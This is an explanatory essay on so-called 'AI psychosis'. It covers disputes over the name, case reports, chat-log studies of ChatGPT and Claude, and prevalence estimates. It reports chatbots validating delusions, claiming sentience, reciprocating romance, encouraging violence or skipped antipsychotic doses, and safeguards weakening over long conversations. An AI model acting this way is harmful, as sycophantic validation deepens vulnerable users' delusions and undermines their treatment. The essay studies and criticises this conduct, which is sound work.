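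In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) go further and argue that the reported cases look more like schizophrenia than delusional disorder, citing bizarre beliefs, dramatic changes in behaviour and possible social withdrawal. Bizarre beliefs are weak evidence for this, because the DSM-5 no longer requires the beliefs in delusional disorder to be plausible. Tong and colleagues also concede that hallucinations, which are typical of schizophrenia, are uncommon in these cases.

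They are more persuasive when they suggest that some users have only overvalued ideas, which are strongly held beliefs that people act on without being completely certain of them. Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, might be one of these users. If so, neither "psychosis" nor "delusional disorder" would describe his condition accurately.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist at UCSF, objects to the "AI" half of the label. He explains in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that "AI psychosis" implies a direct cause, "which may not be true". For one of his patients with bipolar disorder, taking a lot of showers is an early sign of a manic episode, and heavy chatbot use might be the same sort of sign. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which keeps the word "psychosis" that MacCabe wants to replace.

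The term "AI-associated delusions" avoids both objections. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses it, and it appears in the title of a paper by Morrin in The Lancet Psychiatry, which Sim covered for a technology news site. It is the most defensible of the proposed names because it specifies the symptom the accounts describe and leaves the cause open. It would still be too strong for people with overvalued ideas and too narrow for someone whose main problem is mania.

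Tong and colleagues, by contrast, choose "AI-induced psychosis" because they consider it more precise about origins, but explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. This is confusing, since psychiatrists already use the word causally in "substance-induced psychotic disorder". Alban Voppel, who works on AI in psychiatry at McGill, spoke to Kirkey about "chatbot-induced psychosis" and likewise had to add that the chatbot does not cause it.

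### Old delusions in a new medium

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), psychologists at Stockholm and Linköping universities, argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that "AI psychosis" is a "contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology" rather than a new disorder. They argue that people with psychosis have always drawn the media of their time into their delusions, including books, films, music, radio and television. In earlier decades, a patient might have believed that a radio announcer was sending him secret messages. Whatever the medium, the clinical problem is that the patient finds a meaning or an intention that is not there.

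A chatbot, unlike a radio, answers its user. Torous made this point in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* in April 2026, explaining that he can convince a patient that the television is not talking to him because television only works in one direction. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may also help construct the delusion by mirroring the user's language, producing tailored material and validating it without testing it against reality.

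A man who hears a personal warning in a weather forecast has misread the forecast, whereas Brooks's transcript shows that ChatGPT did tell him surveillance was "now probable". He was wrong to believe the message, but it was addressed to him and gave him a new reason to watch the street.

Carlbring and Andersson accept much of this. They write that "Books and films do not converse" and that interactivity may change the risk, because chatbots make it easier to collude with a delusion. Their disagreement with Augustin and colleagues is therefore narrower than their article's title suggests. Both groups think chatbots may be more dangerous than television, but a more dangerous trigger does not necessarily produce a new illness.

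Psychiatry sometimes names a psychosis after its cause. To diagnose substance-induced psychotic disorder, the DSM-5 requires that symptoms begin during or soon after use of a drug, that the drug can produce them, and that nothing else explains them better, such as an illness that began earlier or that continues long after drug use stops. A diagnosis of chatbot-induced psychosis would need the same kind of evidence. Until researchers have it, Carlbring and Andersson are right that the existing diagnoses are enough, although clinicians would still need a phrase for the circumstances in which the illness developed.

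### What depends on the name

Bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and drug-induced psychosis call for different medication and follow-up, and a doctor or family who settled on "AI psychosis" might stop looking for those conditions. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. If everyone blamed the chatbot, the person might go untreated during the months when treatment could help most.

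A clinician can also make the opposite mistake of treating the chatbot only as the subject of the delusion. That clinician may never ask how much the patient uses it, and so miss something that is making the illness worse. One of Palaniyappan's patients, a teenager with psychosis, had a chatbot called Noah that agreed his antipsychotic medicine was "poison" and encouraged him to skip doses. Sakata wants doctors to ask about AI use as routinely as they ask about alcohol or sleep.

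Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the label is now applied too broadly: "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis". He said this obscures the stories of people whom a chatbot may really have made psychotic. Torous specialises in treating psychosis and expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but his clinic did not see one. The label was already used loosely in August 2025, when Jon Kole, a psychiatrist and the medical director of the meditation app Headspace, told reporters that it might mean a belief that can be proved false or an intense relationship with an AI persona.

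Torous has proposed sorting cases by the role the chatbot plays, working with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who represents patients' views at Harvard.

| Role | What happens | Example Torous gives |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | A person unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and develops symptoms |
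| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens an illness the person already has | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance, sleeps less and withdraws |
| Co-author | The chatbot and the user develop a story that encourages risky action | A British teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot supported his plan |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | A person developing schizophrenia believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

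Torous regards the catalyst cases as the truest form of "AI psychosis" and wants clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst, not whether the patient has "AI psychosis". This question is better but hard to answer, because it depends on whether the person would have become ill anyway. The roles can also overlap, since a chatbot might worsen an existing illness in a patient who worships it.

The term "AI psychosis" also suggests that the company that made the chatbot is to blame, while "pre-existing vulnerability" shifts the blame to the user. Neither term settles a lawsuit such as Brooks's. American courts generally hold defendants who are at fault responsible even when the person harmed was unusually vulnerable, so a predisposition would not by itself clear OpenAI. Brooks would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his breakdown.

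The effect on stigma is harder to guess. "Psychosis" is a frightening word, and someone with an overvalued idea might not seek help for fear of being called psychotic. But adding "AI" could make the experience easier to admit, because it suggests that something outside the person went wrong. This could be unfair to people with schizophrenia if the public comes to see chatbot users as victims and everyone else with delusions as simply mad. Roux stressed that psychosis is treatable and that people need hope of getting better, which is true whichever term is used.

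### Professional usage in 2026

Professional bodies and their journals have adopted the press's vocabulary but have not made it a diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine uses "AI psychosis" but adds that it is not a clinical diagnosis. The American Psychological Association's magazine put the term in quotation marks in the title of its September 2026 article *Understanding "AI psychosis"*. The line beneath the title uses the broader phrase "AI-induced psychological harm", which could include much that is not psychosis.

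The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, has been less cautious in its news service. Its podcast episode *Psych News Special Report* drew on an October 2025 analysis by the psychiatrist Adrian Preda and had "AI-Induced Psychosis" in its title. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) used the label in its headline without quotation marks. According to the article, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients with "AI-related delusions" and searched medical records to find out how common "AI-induced psychosis" was. Of these two phrases, only "AI-induced psychosis" implies that AI is the cause.

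The phrase "chatbot psychosis" also appears in psychiatry journals. In their British Journal of Psychiatry editorial *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) state that no formal diagnostic system recognises the term, but they consider the phenomenon real enough to need rigorous testing and action to reduce harm.

Kirkey reported in May 2026 on a screening primer that Palaniyappan and colleagues published in the Canadian Journal of Psychiatry. They place "a phenomenon dubbed 'Chatbot Psychosis'" at one end of a range of risky relationships with AI, which also includes worsening anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. They use the phrase to mean delusional thinking that appears suddenly or gets worse after intense chatbot use.

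The primer advises psychiatrists to ask about chatbots without judgement when a patient is lonely, distressed or at high risk of psychosis. They should find out whether the conversations have become more frequent, whether the patient has named the chatbot or made it their main confidant, and whether it has confirmed a belief that other people doubted. Psychiatrists can ask these questions without first deciding what to call the condition, and the answers would help show which of Torous's roles the chatbot had played.

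## What the evidence shows about cause and frequency

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots can start a delusion or only strengthen one, and nobody has yet measured how often either happens.

### Starting a delusion or strengthening one

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) sorted patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee by the roles that Torous proposed. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, they found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. They judged the chatbot an amplifier for 18 of these patients, the object of the delusion for six and a catalyst for only three. The remaining patient fitted none of the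 roles.

By this count, chatbots mostly strengthen an existing illness. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. First episodes often build up over weeks or months, so a chatbot may amplify symptoms that nobody has diagnosed yet. The sorting was also rough, because the raters worked from clinical notes without chat logs, and they disagreed about roughly one patient in six.

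Part of the dispute is over what counts as starting a delusion. On the 0-to-6 scale that Girgis describes, a person might come to a chatbot with an idea at 2 and leave with it at 6. The chatbot would then have strengthened an existing idea and helped produce a delusion where there was none. It is harder to tell whether the person would have reached 6 without the chatbot. Three case reports offer evidence on this, but each could be explained another way.

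Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe the 26-year-old woman with racing ideas and pressured speech whom Olisaeloka and colleagues also discuss. She worked in medicine and had depression, anxiety and ADHD, but had never been psychotic or manic. After a stretch on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she asked ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

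She was taking a prescribed stimulant, had gone a second night without sleep, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Any of these could have contributed. She relapsed three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement. The stimulant and the lost sleep were present both times, which suggests that she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, though it doesn't show that she would have done so the first time. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and conclude that the chatbot helped form the original delusions.

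*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a case with fewer possible causes besides chatbot use. Munkholm and Østergaard found no drug use, no physical illness and no personal or family history of mental illness. The patient, a man in his twenties, had started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

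This case is the best published evidence that a chatbot can set off an illness in someone with no known vulnerability. But the twenties are a common age for a first episode, with or without a chatbot. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, a study of eastern England, found that half the patients were under 24 when they first came to the services. Bipolar disorder can begin with a manic episode in someone with no family history of mania, and seven months of good health do not rule it out. Mania also makes people talk more, so some of the man's heavy chatbot use may have been an early symptom. The case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, as Munkholm and Østergaard conclude, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

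The third report, Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him, "you might be a prototype for what's next." Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

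There is better evidence that ChatGPT interfered with the patient's treatment. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication. Doctors detained him in hospital, where he accepted it, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved, but treatment, sleep and time away from drugs may also have helped, so it is impossible to say how much the ban contributed.

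Case reports also have a selection problem, as Sakata's 12 patients did. Doctors write up patients whose chatbots said something startling, but not heavy users who stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right about onset but is a little too strict about worsening, since a patient who refuses medicine on a chatbot's advice can get worse as a result.

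### What the chat logs add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest published collection of these conversations, with 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The study was led by Stanford, and the Human Line Project supplied most of the participants. It uses 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for a message, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Because there were far too many messages to label by hand, the researchers had a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code and counted the scores above a cutoff.

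People then labelled a sample of 560 messages, and Gemini agreed with the majority of raters 78% of the time. Its score on kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 that the human raters reached among themselves. Gemini wrongly applied a code 116 times in the sample and missed one eight times, so the published rates are probably too high.

Some of the study's results are much firmer than others. The study reports that the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21% of its messages, and people who checked 14 of the labels behind that figure confirmed 13. It also reports that the chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of messages, but people confirmed only four of the 13 labels they checked.

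Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. When a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but a person falling in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it longer anyway.

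The paper contradicts itself in three places:

- **Sycophancy.** The text finds it in more than 80% of chatbot messages, while a chart caption has more than 70%. The chart averages across participants. The higher figure may pool all the messages, more than half of which came from just three people's logs. The tables list only the separate kinds of sycophancy, so they do not settle it.
- **Romantic interest.** One passage finds it in all 19 logs and another in 15. The table explains the lower number, because it counts only users with at least five such messages.
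- **Violence.** The introduction and a chart have the chatbot encouraging violent thoughts in a third of cases, but a later passage gives 17%. The chart's figure for *discouraging* violence is 16.7%, so the writers may have mixed up the two.

The evidence for the alarming figure on violence is weak, whichever version of the figure is correct. Only 82 messages expressed violent thoughts, and two users sent five or more of them. When people checked ten chatbot messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence, they agreed with the label on three.

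The study is not independent of the press coverage either. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, journalists referred others, and Brisson and Brooks helped find participants, according to the acknowledgments. Reporters had confirmed some of the events, which makes those accounts more credible.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so it means little that all 19 users had them. They also did not label chats from a comparison group of people who stayed well. ChatGPT may have flattered those people just as often, in which case flattery alone would not explain who became deluded.

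*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, comes closer to an experiment, though it tests chatbots rather than people. The researchers took stretches of conversation from 18 of the users and had other models write the next reply. The original chatbots had shown delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86% of the replies. GPT-4o did so in 50% when the researchers ran it again, and the later GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. The 86% figure is high partly because the researchers had chosen the worst stretches.

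They also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model was given. With 350 more messages included, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. This supports Torous's suspicion that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but it doesn't show how the replies affect the people who read them.

### How often it happens

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* points out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week.

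Some of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate are probably not ill. OpenAI warns in a footnote that detecting something rare means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 100 people in a million are psychotic, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy people. It will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are healthy. OpenAI published no error rate for its estimate, so the number of real cases is unknown.

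The estimate also leaves out when each person became ill. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and sends ChatGPT a delusional message counts the same as someone whose delusion began in the chat. The weekly figures also cannot be added up over a year, because many people would be counted more than once.

### How many users would fall ill anyway

Many ChatGPT users would develop psychosis in any year even if chatbots had no effect. *Incidence of Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses in England, 1950–2009*, a review of earlier studies, puts the rate at 31.7 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have 253,600 new cases a year, or nearly 4,900 a week.

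The rate of new cases of psychotic disorders varies widely by place. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* gives rates for all psychotic disorders in São Paulo and in Chengalpattu, India, and *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports a high rate for southeast London.

| Place | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected among 800 million users |
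|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 15.8 | 126,400 |
| England, pooled | 31.7 | 253,600 |
| Chengalpattu | 45.9 | 367,200 |
| Southeast London | 63.1 | 504,800 |

The table gives only a sense of scale. ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of the population in any of these places, and their ages affect the comparison because psychosis often begins in early adulthood. The studies also count only people whom health services diagnosed, so they miss anyone who never sought help.

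OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week includes everyone with possible signs, however long they have had them, while the English rate behind the figure of 253,600 a year covers only new diagnoses. If 253,600 people fell ill each year and each showed signs for an average of 2.2 years, about 560,000 would be showing signs in any given week. Schizophrenia often lasts much longer than that. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with chatbots having no effect, but also with their having a substantial one.

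Chatbots could cause many new cases of psychosis without any single clinic noticing. A 10% increase would mean about 25,000 more new cases a year, some 60 times the 414 cases of all kinds that the Human Line Project had collected by May 2026. But a clinic that normally sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year would see only ten more, which is about how much its numbers vary by chance. Torous's clinic saw no wave of patients, which is evidence against an enormous effect but only weak evidence against one of this size.

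The Human Line Project's count is loosely defined and depends on who chooses to write in, so it cannot show how common these cases are. It also cannot establish cause, because nobody knows how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

### Hospital records and Claude conversations

Medical records avoid some of these problems, because a clinician has seen the patient. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The words turned up in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with a chatbot having done harm.

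The 38 Danish cases are 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. They cover almost three years and several kinds of harm, including eating disorders and self-harm. Only 11 were mainly about delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that might help them, for instance to learn about their illness or for company.

Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed cases. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of chatbots in the notes rose over time, but he attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

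The newer Vanderbilt figure, 28 of 215,712 patients or 0.013%, has the same weakness. Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but it is hard to see how, because the figures measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of all users in one week, and its 0.01%, which looks closest to the Vanderbilt figure, is a share of messages.

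*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, by researchers at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers had Claude models grade the conversations for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. They rated the risk severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. They consider this a minimum, since people do not always tell the chatbot what they did afterwards.

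Some of the severe conversations closely resemble the press cases. Claude told users that they were prophets, or wrote "CONFIRMED" when they described being under surveillance. But a conversation could also count as severe because Claude made up information, and the distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. If Claude wrongly convinces a user that an ex-partner is a narcissist, the user has a false belief but isn't psychotic. The percentages also can't be used to count people, because one person in a spiral may have a hundred conversations or one very long one.

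### The claim that most members had no history of mental illness

The Human Line Project says over 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. If that held for everyone who spirals, it would strongly support Brisson's view that this can happen to anyone. BCSS gives a similar figure for the people Brooks has met, but it concerns higher education.

The figure is based on what members and their families report. None of the questions that Patriquin lists from the project's questionnaires is about earlier illness, so it is unclear what question people were answering. Someone with untreated depression might well say they had no history of mental illness. Many members are relatives of the person who became ill, so it is also unclear whose history the percentage describes.

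Selection bias alone could produce such a figure. For example, 1,000 people might spiral, of whom 800 have a history of mental illness and 200 do not. The families of the 800 already have an explanation, so perhaps only 5% join a chatbot support group. The families of the other 200 have no such explanation, so perhaps 30% join. The group would then have 40 members with a history and 60 without. It could truthfully say that 60% of its members had no history, although this was true of only 20% of the people who spiralled. These joining rates are invented, but the difference between them is plausible.

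The Vanderbilt records show that a first psychotic episode is not the same as a clean psychiatric history, so the wording of these figures matters. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in a first psychotic episode, which sounds similar to the project's figure. But 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients must have been among them. And 25 of the 28 had a record of psychiatric medication, though some may have started it during the episode. Vanderbilt's sample is probably skewed in the opposite direction from the project's, since it includes only people who reached psychiatric care, while some of the project's members may never have seen a doctor about what happened to them.
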